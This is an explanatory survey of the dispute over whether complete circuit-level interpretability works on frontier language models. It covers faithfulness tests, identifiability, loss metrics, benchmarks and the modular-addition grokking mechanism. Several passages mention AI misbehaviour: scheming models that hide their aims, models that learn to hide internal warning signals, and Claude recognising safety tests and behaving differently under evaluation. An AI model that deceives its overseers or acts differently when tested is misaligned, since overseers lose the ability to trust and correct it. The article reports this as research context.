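# Has ambitious circuit-level interpretability gained traction on frontier language models?

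## The dispute over whether language models can be fully reverse-engineered

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers read a network's internal numbers, and often change them, to explain its behavior. Early work dealt with image classifiers. The field then turned to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

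Language models are trained rather than written line by line like ordinary software. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts text well. The result is something like a working program without source code or documentation. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that researchers can see every parameter and every intermediate result, or activation, but they do not know what the numbers mean.

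Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety describes reverse-engineering a model as breaking it into interacting components, stating formally what each one computes, and testing whether the components have the predicted effects. *Ambitious interpretability* aims to explain a whole network this way, completely or nearly so. *Pragmatic interpretability* uses partial understanding to solve a chosen problem, and its practitioners judge it by results on that problem. The two camps disagree about whether the ambitious program has made progress on frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

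### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a string of *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds its output to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The running list at each token position is called the *residual stream*.

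Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network called the MLP, which processes each position separately. Each hidden unit in the MLP is an *MLP neuron*, and its activation is a single number. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, often partly at random, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

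Heads and neurons are parts of a model's architecture. Researchers also talk about *features*, which are units of the model's computation that they take to represent a single understandable concept, and *circuits*, which are sets of connected components or features that together produce a given behavior.

To answer "What is the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?", a model has to identify the country as France, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, "euro". A simple circuit for this would have an Eiffel Tower feature activate a France feature, which then combines with the request for a currency to favor "euro". Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 survey of the field for general readers, describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for the middle step. They found a representation of France in Claude's activations,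 and when they replaced it with one of China, Claude answered with the yuan.

Changing the answer by swapping the France feature is stronger evidence than finding the feature active. The feature could be active just because it is associated with the tower, without influencing the answer. If swapping it changes the answer, later steps use it. Most of the circuit is still unknown, including which neurons got from the tower to the country, which attention heads carried the result forward, and whether a second route also leads to "euro".

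Researchers look for those missing parts with more interventions. In one that Nanda described on the podcast, the experimenter asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and then which sport Babe Ruth plays, and copies the activations of one chunk of the network from the Jordan run into the Ruth run. If the answer switches to basketball, that chunk carries the fact that Jordan plays basketball. In *ablation*, a cruder method, the experimenter removes a component, or fixes it at an average value, and sees what changes.

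An intervention on a model can work even if the explanation for it is wrong. Nanda's example is a paper from David Bau's research group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had instead added a much stronger association on top of the old one. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Anyone who wants a complete account of the network has to rule out this kind of mistake everywhere in it.

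Many neurons in language models look *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes the models harder to reverse-engineer. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version with three neurons, in which the first and second firing together mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". A thousand neurons would yield 499,500 such pairs. But if all three neurons in the example fire, they could mean a cat and a chair or a cat and some bread, so the scheme works only while few concepts are present at once. Real networks use graded activations across many neurons, but they face the same trade-off between capacity and ambiguity. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network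 meant to undo this mixing by learning to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### What the skeptics have said

The most discussed statement of doubt came from people who had worked on the ambitious program themselves. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained why their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding goal. They saw "genuine partial progress" in the field, including the discovery that models plan ahead, and they put these successes down to understanding that was useful but highly incomplete. "Grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach," they wrote, and they named five obstacles:

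1. Superposition hides a model's concepts, especially where it spreads them across layers.
2. Current models rely more and more on random sampling, many-turn interactions and calls to outside tools, which makes the algorithm in need of explanation much more complex.
3. Sparse autoencoders and other dictionary methods reproduce a model's activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
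4. Networks exhibit self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, so causal experiments do not give clean information.
5. Models built to be interpretable have improved, but nothing suggests that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models.

In a footnote, the team explains the view of neural networks behind this list. They suspect that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors driving its behavior, and a long tail of messier, more obscure heuristics that also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded on the legible part but made little progress on the tail. They add that their change of direction does not depend on this view.

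The Google DeepMind team wrote that they could not rule out ambitious reverse-engineering succeeding with more time and investment, and they called it "one bet among several". They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up, and conceded that in a strictly technical sense they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They were judging how far away the goal is and what an additional researcher should work on. The claim that no route has shown traction on the largest models is stronger, because a field can be far from its goal and still be moving toward it.

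Nanda has been blunter in speech, though some of his bluntest remarks are narrow in scope. In a March 2025 conversation published as *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), he used the phrase "so hopeless" about the idea that a model contains a true set of concepts which the right sparse autoencoder would decipher perfectly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said, with an expletive, that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless. He was discussing a case in which Anthropic wanted to stop a Claude model from recognizing safety tests as tests, and a simple subtraction of activations had worked. The remark was about what the ambitious work contributed to that practical problem, and it leaves open whether the work had brought anyone closer to a full account.

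More generally, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. The phrase "probably dead", which people quote as Nanda's view of the most ambitious vision, is a paraphrase from the introduction to Wiblin's interview.

Dan Hendrycks, a longtime critic of the field, and Hiscott make the broadest claim, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They write that after more than a decade of effort, the returns from interpretability "have been roughly nonexistent", and that as a matter of strategy "we should assume it will not work out". Their evidence is a series of methods that first excited researchers and then disappointed them. In a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters,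 months of intensive work identified a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue on theoretical grounds that a short explanation cannot capture so complex a system. Their claim about returns concerns past results, however, so a single well-tested success on a frontier model would count against it. The article also does not cover work from the year and a half after its publication.

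Astral Codex Ten gives a similar but milder account, in which methods that had worked on artificially simple networks had failed on real language models by 2024 and 2025. It describes the tools of 2026 as marginally useful and says nobody should rely on them.

The most extreme position is that nobody could ever explain the best models in a useful way, because faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they describe. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, describes this position and argues against it. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living organisms, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a reason to keep trying, but it does not show that a complete explanation would be short enough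 to use.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Within a week of the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious program in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The essay gives Gao's personal opinion, not OpenAI's. It offers two reasons for wanting to understand a network fully even though partial methods produce useful results sooner.

One argument for ambitious interpretability is that studying a model's mechanisms can distinguish between hypotheses that its behavior cannot. A scheming model, which behaves well for now to serve a hidden aim, may give the same answers as a model with no such aim. Gao compares behavioral testing to debugging a program with print statements. Each run provides only a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly,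 and often reveals several unnoticed false assumptions at once. The comparison illustrates the benefit of interpretability better than its difficulty, because a programmer has already named the variables that a debugger displays, while most of the work in interpreting a neural network is figuring out what its variables represent.

The other reason is that knowledge of mechanisms may outlast today's models. Gao expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to look very different from current systems. He thinks relying on a safety technique that works for unknown reasons is like fixing software by flipping settings until it runs, with no idea when it will break again. Developers who know why a technique works can better judge which changes would defeat it. One commenter on the essay raised a related worry about partial methods, which is that training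 a model against a warning signal from its internals rewards the model for hiding whatever set off the signal. The commenter thought deeper understanding might hold up better under that pressure, and would at least help developers fix the cause.

Gao also disputes that the program has stalled, arguing that circuits have become simpler and more rigorously tested. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple language task contained over two dozen whole attention heads, or more than 1,500 channels at 64 per head, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they ablated everything outside the circuit by fixing it at its average over the model's general training text, while the earlier work used averages over examples of the task alone.

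Gao points out that the comparison is weakened by a difference between the models. The 2022 circuit came from an existing model, while the newer circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to read. Some of the simplicity therefore comes from the models rather than from better ways of explaining them. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, but concedes that this approach cannot itself scale to the frontier. The hope is that researchers would learn from an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. For work on frontier models, Gao points to Anthropic's circuit tracing, which the essay describes as giving up some rigor for scale. Gao's results therefore show progress toward the ambitious goal in small models, but do not contradict a skeptic whose claim is only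 about the largest ones.

The first commenter on Gao's essay instead questioned what "fully understand" could mean. The commenter argued that a person cannot hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even if the person only has to answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time, being certain of the answer requires checking the whole network for hidden structure that would overturn it. The commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if good evidence short of certainty is enough. Gao admits in the essay to having no watertight definition of full understanding, and proposes to measure progress with tests that become stricter over time. The commenter still wanted the ambitious research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

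The dispute affects how the several hundred people now working in the field should spend their time. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce the resources for mechanistic work and study models from the top down, through patterns of activity across many neurons. The Google DeepMind team would keep some researchers on reverse-engineering but direct additional ones to safety problems that they can test on current models, in part because the team wants results within about ten years and takes seriously the chance of AGI in two to five. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he did not want massive cuts to the field. In the March 2025 conversation, he said that research aimed at scientific understanding for its own sake would look much less promising if he put the chance of AGI within two years above 50 percent, which he did not. A critic replying to the DeepMind post objected to choosing projects this way,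 arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Moving people off an ambitious route now could waste years of work if that route is already succeeding on frontier models, but if none is, those people could be doing safety work that partial understanding already makes possible.

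## What would count as traction

Traction on frontier models would be measurable progress toward the ambitious goal, and no single number captures that. Most of the argument between the two camps comes down to six criteria, and a result can do well on some of them and badly on others:

- *Coverage*: how much of a model's behavior, or what share of prompts, the explanation accounts for.
- *Faithfulness under intervention*: whether the model behaves as the explanation implies when researchers change its internals.
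- *Prediction*: whether the explanation correctly forecasts behavior that nobody had yet observed.
- *Trend with size and cost*: whether results hold up on larger models, and at what price.
- *Advantage over simpler methods*: whether the method does some job better than cheap alternatives such as rewording the prompt.
- *Replication*: whether other people get the same result.

### Coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to take a set of prompts, try to explain what the model does on each, and report how often that works. The result depends heavily on who picked the prompts. Circuit studies usually focus on a narrow task. A standard one is indirect-object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann".

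A circuit found for one version of a task may not work for another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to search GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for a circuit made of 5 percent of the model's connections. The circuit found using two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler added and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because the score was already poor on the original sentences, the drop is weaker evidence than a drop from a good score would be.

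A component can also do different jobs in different tasks, so an explanation that fits one task may be wrong about the component in general. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines what a single weight does across all of a model's training text. An automated pipeline removes the weight, records where the model's predictions change, and proposes a rule for when the weight matters. The rule's score is the share of the removal's effect it accounts for. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed this test in models trained to have mostly zero weights, and far fewer did in ordinary models.

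A commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the possibility that researchers might divide all the relevant data into small subsets and find a valid explanation for each, yet have no explanation that holds for the whole. Counting explained prompts would not reveal this problem, because coverage could reach 100 percent without anyone understanding the model as one system.

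### Four tests of faithfulness

Researchers can test an explanation by disabling every part of the model that it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behavior persists. How strict the test is depends on what they replace those parts with.

In the mildest common version of this test, researchers freeze the output of every component outside the circuit at its average over examples of the task. That average still contains whatever information the examples share. If every prompt describes one person giving something to another, the frozen components can still indicate that a name comes next, and the circuit gets credit for something it does not explain. The 2022 indirect-object circuit passed a test of this kind.

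Averages over the model's general training text remove most of that help. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used such averages on small models trained to write Python code. They also ran the test in reverse, disabling only the circuit, and performance collapsed. So on those tasks the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

Gao and colleagues used averages rather than activation patching, which swaps in activations from a paired prompt, because patching can miss whole parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations never disturbs the part of the network that copies the name to the end of the prompt. A circuit without that part would still score well. In their early experiments, patching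 gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

*Causal scrubbing* is stricter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, turn an explanation into a set of claims about which internal values researchers can exchange without changing the behavior, and then make the exchanges. An explanation has to meet two conditions:

1. If it treats two values of a component as meaning the same thing, they must be interchangeable. Suppose a neuron supposedly signals "this variable holds a string" whenever its activation exceeds some threshold. Replacing one value above the threshold with another must then make no difference.
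2. If it calls a component irrelevant, that component must be able to take any value that it takes anywhere in the training text.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced causal scrubbing in a series of posts, *Causal Scrubbing*, which applied the method to a small language model and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance. Gao and colleagues say their own circuits fall short of this standard. The circuits meet the first condition on only some tasks, and in early trials the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argue that using the weaker test does little harm, since pushing a network into an unusual state should damage its performance far more often than improve it. That is plausible, but a particular circuit could be an exception.

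In the most demanding test on Gao's list, someone writes a description of what a feature responds to, for example "positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones". A person or a second model then uses only this description and the text to estimate the feature's activation at every token, and the researchers replace the real activations with these estimates. If the network performs as well as before, the description contains the information that its performance depends on. Vague descriptions fail, and so do ones that state when a feature is active but not how strongly. In one of Gao and colleagues' circuits, a component takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so "responds to lists" would not be enough. A complete account would also have to pass causal scrubbing, which checks the connections between parts.

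In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the strongest metrics anyone can think of "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Gao proposes starting with weaker metrics and moving to stricter ones as methods begin to pass, noting that AI capabilities advanced rapidly and measurably even though nobody had a good definition of AGI. Gao also acknowledges that researchers have little reason to attempt a harder test unless their colleagues value rigor for its own sake, because a circuit that passes it can look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one.

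A faithfulness score therefore means little without the name of the test. Even on the same test, the circuit with the higher score is not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on their faithfulness scores and on how well they reproduced the model's behavior on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated discovery methods, the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

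How often the scores misranked circuits depended heavily on what replaced the disabled parts' activations. Geng and colleagues built circuits by altering a known one for a task about which of two years comes later. Among these circuits, the error rate was 4.4 percent when they used activations from other prompts and 53.4 percent when they used zeros. In the pairs misranked under zeros, the circuit with the higher score was about 26 percentage points worse on new prompts. They attribute the errors to replaced signals feeding into the remaining parts, which then have to work under conditions that never occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent cases. Their standard of comparison also ran the circuits with replaced signals, so it doesn't show the undisturbed mechanism either. But it is enough to show that small differences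 in faithfulness scores are weak grounds for preferring one explanation to another.

### Why "the mechanism" may be the wrong phrase

Even if a circuit passes its test perfectly, another circuit might pass it too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They used networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

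A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and accept either case. The outputs are identical, but the intermediate steps differ, and a mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues ran each sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these sub-networks, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when the researchers changed the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

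The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow these to one. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

An ablation test can show that a circuit is capable of producing the behavior. To call it *the* mechanism, researchers would also have to rule out alternatives, which they rarely attempt and could not do exhaustively in a large model. Some networks may have no single mechanism, because they contain several redundant routes that would each work alone. Someone who audits one route for signs of deception and finds it harmless has learned little about the others.

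Comparing intermediate steps helps only partly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes *behavioral faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness is closer to the ambitious program's goal, but in the XOR network both candidate algorithms passed a test of intermediate steps.

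Méloux and colleagues see two reasonable responses. One is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets researchers predict and control the model. The other is to tighten the criteria, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for every internal state, including those it leaves out. Causal abstraction offers one way to state such requirements. Geiger (2025) uses this mathematical framework to describe patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in common terms.

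Nobody knows how far the result extends to language models. Their training data is far more varied than a table of four inputs, and training on it may eliminate many rival explanations, as training on several functions did in the toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

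### Predicting new behavior

A correct explanation should let researchers predict what the model will do on inputs they have not tried. Gao and colleagues' study of bracket counting is a good example. Their small model has to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. In the circuit they describe, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

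Counting by averaging is fragile, and the circuit implies two specific failures. Stray open brackets in an earlier code comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with only one. Both failures occurred in the full model as well as in the isolated circuit. The failure on long lists also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, so those models may count brackets the same way, although a model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

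Predictions like these are hard to fake by adjusting an ablation test. They can still mislead if they could have been made without looking inside the model, as someone might guess that long inputs would confuse a small model. A fair test therefore has to compare these predictions with those of people or systems that see only the model's behavior.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. It built an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behavior in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and seeing what changes. AI agents then tried to predict the results of those edits. Agents with interpretability tools that read a model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is evidence that the tools don't help predict everyday behavior. It is weaker evidence about circuit explanations, which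 are narrower in scope and which the agents did not use.

### Size, cost and the meaning of "97.5 percent"

Progress on small models counts toward traction at the frontier only if it carries over to much larger models. Researchers can plot explanation quality against model size, but they also have to consider how much computing power the method needs and how large the models can get. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they report difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable. Even an excellent trend across small models can therefore give little reason to expect an interpretable frontier model.

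Some methods approximate an existing model instead of training a new one. Researchers then insert the approximation, such as the output of a sparse autoencoder, into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. The usual unit is the *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token, and papers often convert it into a percentage of "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with approximation − original loss) / (loss with layer removed − original loss)

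If the original loss is 2.0, removing the layer raises it to 10.0, and inserting the approximation gives 2.2, then loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/8.0, or 97.5 percent. Removing a whole layer's signal can wreck a model, which makes the denominator so large that almost any sensible approximation will score well. With a gentler form of removal that raised the loss only to 5.0, the same approximation would score 93.3 percent.

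Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposes asking instead how much training compute an ordinary model would need to predict equally well. This is the *compute-equivalent loss*. It relies on scaling curves, which describe how loss falls as compute (C) grows:

loss = irreducible loss + k / C^α

Here k is a constant, α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss, and the irreducible loss is the part no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. If the irreducible loss in the example is 1.7 and α is 0.15, the original model is 0.3 above that minimum and the model with the approximation is 0.5 above it. The ratio of compute is (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 30, so an approximation that "recovers" 97.5 percent of the loss reduces the model to the level of one trained on about a thirtieth of the compute.

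The percentage of loss recovered becomes less informative as models improve. A weaker model might have an original loss of 4.0, a loss of 12.0 with the layer removed and 4.2 with the approximation. Loss recovered is again 97.5 percent, but here the approximation matches a model trained with more than half the original compute. A commenter on Bushnaq's note suggested that destroying 95 percent of GPT-4's circuits might change its output only modestly, because the remaining 5 percent could handle most of the common, easy predictions. The circuits that distinguish a frontier model from a mediocre one may account for a very small part of the loss.

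Compute-equivalent loss also has weaknesses. It requires a scaling curve for the model, which is hard to obtain, and the result is sensitive to that curve. If the irreducible loss in the first example were 1.5 instead of 1.7, the result would be about one ninth instead of one thirtieth. Even a good score doesn't prove understanding. As Bushnaq points out, using a network's original neurons reproduces its activations perfectly but explains nothing. The measure is best used as a rough check on how much of a model's ability an approximation has lost. For the best published dictionary Bushnaq knew of, which was trained on GPT-4, the estimate was that a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would do as well.

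### Simpler methods, shared benchmarks and replication

Interpretability tools take a lot of work to build, so researchers also ask whether they beat simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team expected a classifier built on a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but found that it mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person. Testing a tool only on targets researchers have already chosen will therefore undervalue one that is better at finding new targets. An explanation can also be true even if it does worse than a simpler method on such a test.

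Studies used to be hard to compare because each team chose its own tasks and scores. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and scores. Its circuit track tests whether a method can find the connections that matter for a task. Its causal variable track tests whether a method can locate a specific concept in the activations, so that changing the concept there changes the answer as expected. On the causal variable track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations.

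The tasks include indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, and the largest of the four models is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For circuits, the benchmark calculates faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the network favors the right answer over an alternative, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. It repeats this for nine circuit sizes and reports two summaries. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

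The performance ratio and the distance measure different things. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does, which pushes f above 1. This raises the performance ratio, even though the circuit behaves less like the model it is supposed to explain. The distance is the relevant number for the ambitious goal, which includes explaining a model's mistakes.

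Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition built on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and a fourth entered two methods for causal variables. Entrants improved on earlier results in both tracks, for example by averaging the scores of several methods. On indirect-object identification, the easier task, the best distance was 0.03 or less for every model, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits, which leaves little room for improvement. On the harder science questions, the best listed distance for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. The benchmark provides no direct evidence about models of frontier size. Geng and colleagues' 2026 results also apply to rankings like these, because the benchmark scores circuits by replacing signals outside them.

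Shared tasks and hidden test data make replication easier, but reproducing a number is the weakest form of replication, because two teams that use the same tool and the same ablation can make the same error. Agreement between methods that work differently is more convincing. Even reproducing a number is difficult for the strongest commercial models, because outsiders generally cannot access the weights.

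### Payoffs or rigor

The two camps disagree about how to weigh these criteria. The Google DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work as it judges everything else, "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". Its best argument is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. The team reduced their approximation error but learned little about whether they represented a model interpretably. Nobody could say how low the error had to be, or what a given error allowed researchers to do. Experiments on concrete tasks produced clearer results within months, including the disappointing one about classifiers, and the team redirected its effort.

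Gao would judge the work by how rigorously it explains the model, because a method that works for unknown reasons can fail without warning. The DeepMind team recognizes this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their intention to lie. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such models but miss a careful deceiver. Practical benefits are also a poor measure of progress if the main benefit of understanding comes only once an account is complete enough to rule out hidden structure.

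The two standards can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. Anthropic subtracted activations to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing safety tests, which raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from zero to roughly 8 percent. This is an excellent result by DeepMind's standard, since it repaired a safety evaluation of a frontier model. It is a minor one by Gao's, because nobody explained how the model recognizes a test or what it does with the information. The bracket-counting circuit ranks higher by Gao's standard because researchers can follow it from input to output and it passed a fairly strict ablation test. It ranks lower by DeepMind's, since it solves no safety problem and belongs to a tiny model.

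Both standards treat prediction as a test. The DeepMind team accepts making a falsifiable prediction as a task in itself, and its examples include handcrafted inputs that test whether researchers understand a model. The misleading brackets were inputs of this kind. Both sides would count it as progress if researchers used a frontier model's mechanism to make a surprising prediction that someone could not have made from its transcripts alone.

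## Complete mechanisms in small models and why they stop there

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a transformer in a small network that does modular addition. In this kind of arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network soon got these pairs right but failed on the others for thousands more passes through the data. Around the 10,000th pass, it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

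### Adding by rotation

The network had learned to add by rotating. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 placed around a circle, with the number a at an angle of wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets the spacing. When k is 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other. When k is 14, each number sits 14 places further round than the one before it. The network's embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, stores the position of a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the position of b in the same way. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these values according to the addition formulas of trigonometry:

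cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Together they give the position of a + b on the circle. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn ends where it began. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. With a single circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The trained network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

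Nanda and colleagues first found signs of this algorithm in the weights. The embedding contained strong waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them. The output layer read from just ten directions in the MLP's activations. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the activations. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

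The team then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values computed from the formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 percent. This is close to the most demanding test on Gao's list, in which activations computed from the explanation replace the real ones, although here the other 79 neurons kept their real values. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output hurt the network's performance, while keeping only those five, the part the team could explain, cut the loss by 70 percent.

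The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and saw the rotation mechanism start to form after about 1,400 passes. Performance on unseen pairs jumped much later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the answers the network had memorized. The team still could not predict when the jump would happen.

### A clock or a pizza

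Other researchers soon questioned how general the account was. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. They named the rotation algorithm the Clock, and found that some networks seemed to use a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two inputs' positions on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a point is on.

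The two algorithms give candidate answers different scores:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks every score toward zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the center. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on all of them. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, but with three circles it reached 91.4 percent. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. This network's attention was fixed at a constant value, while a network with ordinary attention looked like a Clock. Changing the strength of attention or the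 width of the network could switch it between the two algorithms, even with the same training data.

That conclusion is now disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza networks share a single algorithm when described abstractly enough. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both types, the inputs to the first-layer neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variance. They concluded that a network could implement the Clock, but in practice none does so naturally.

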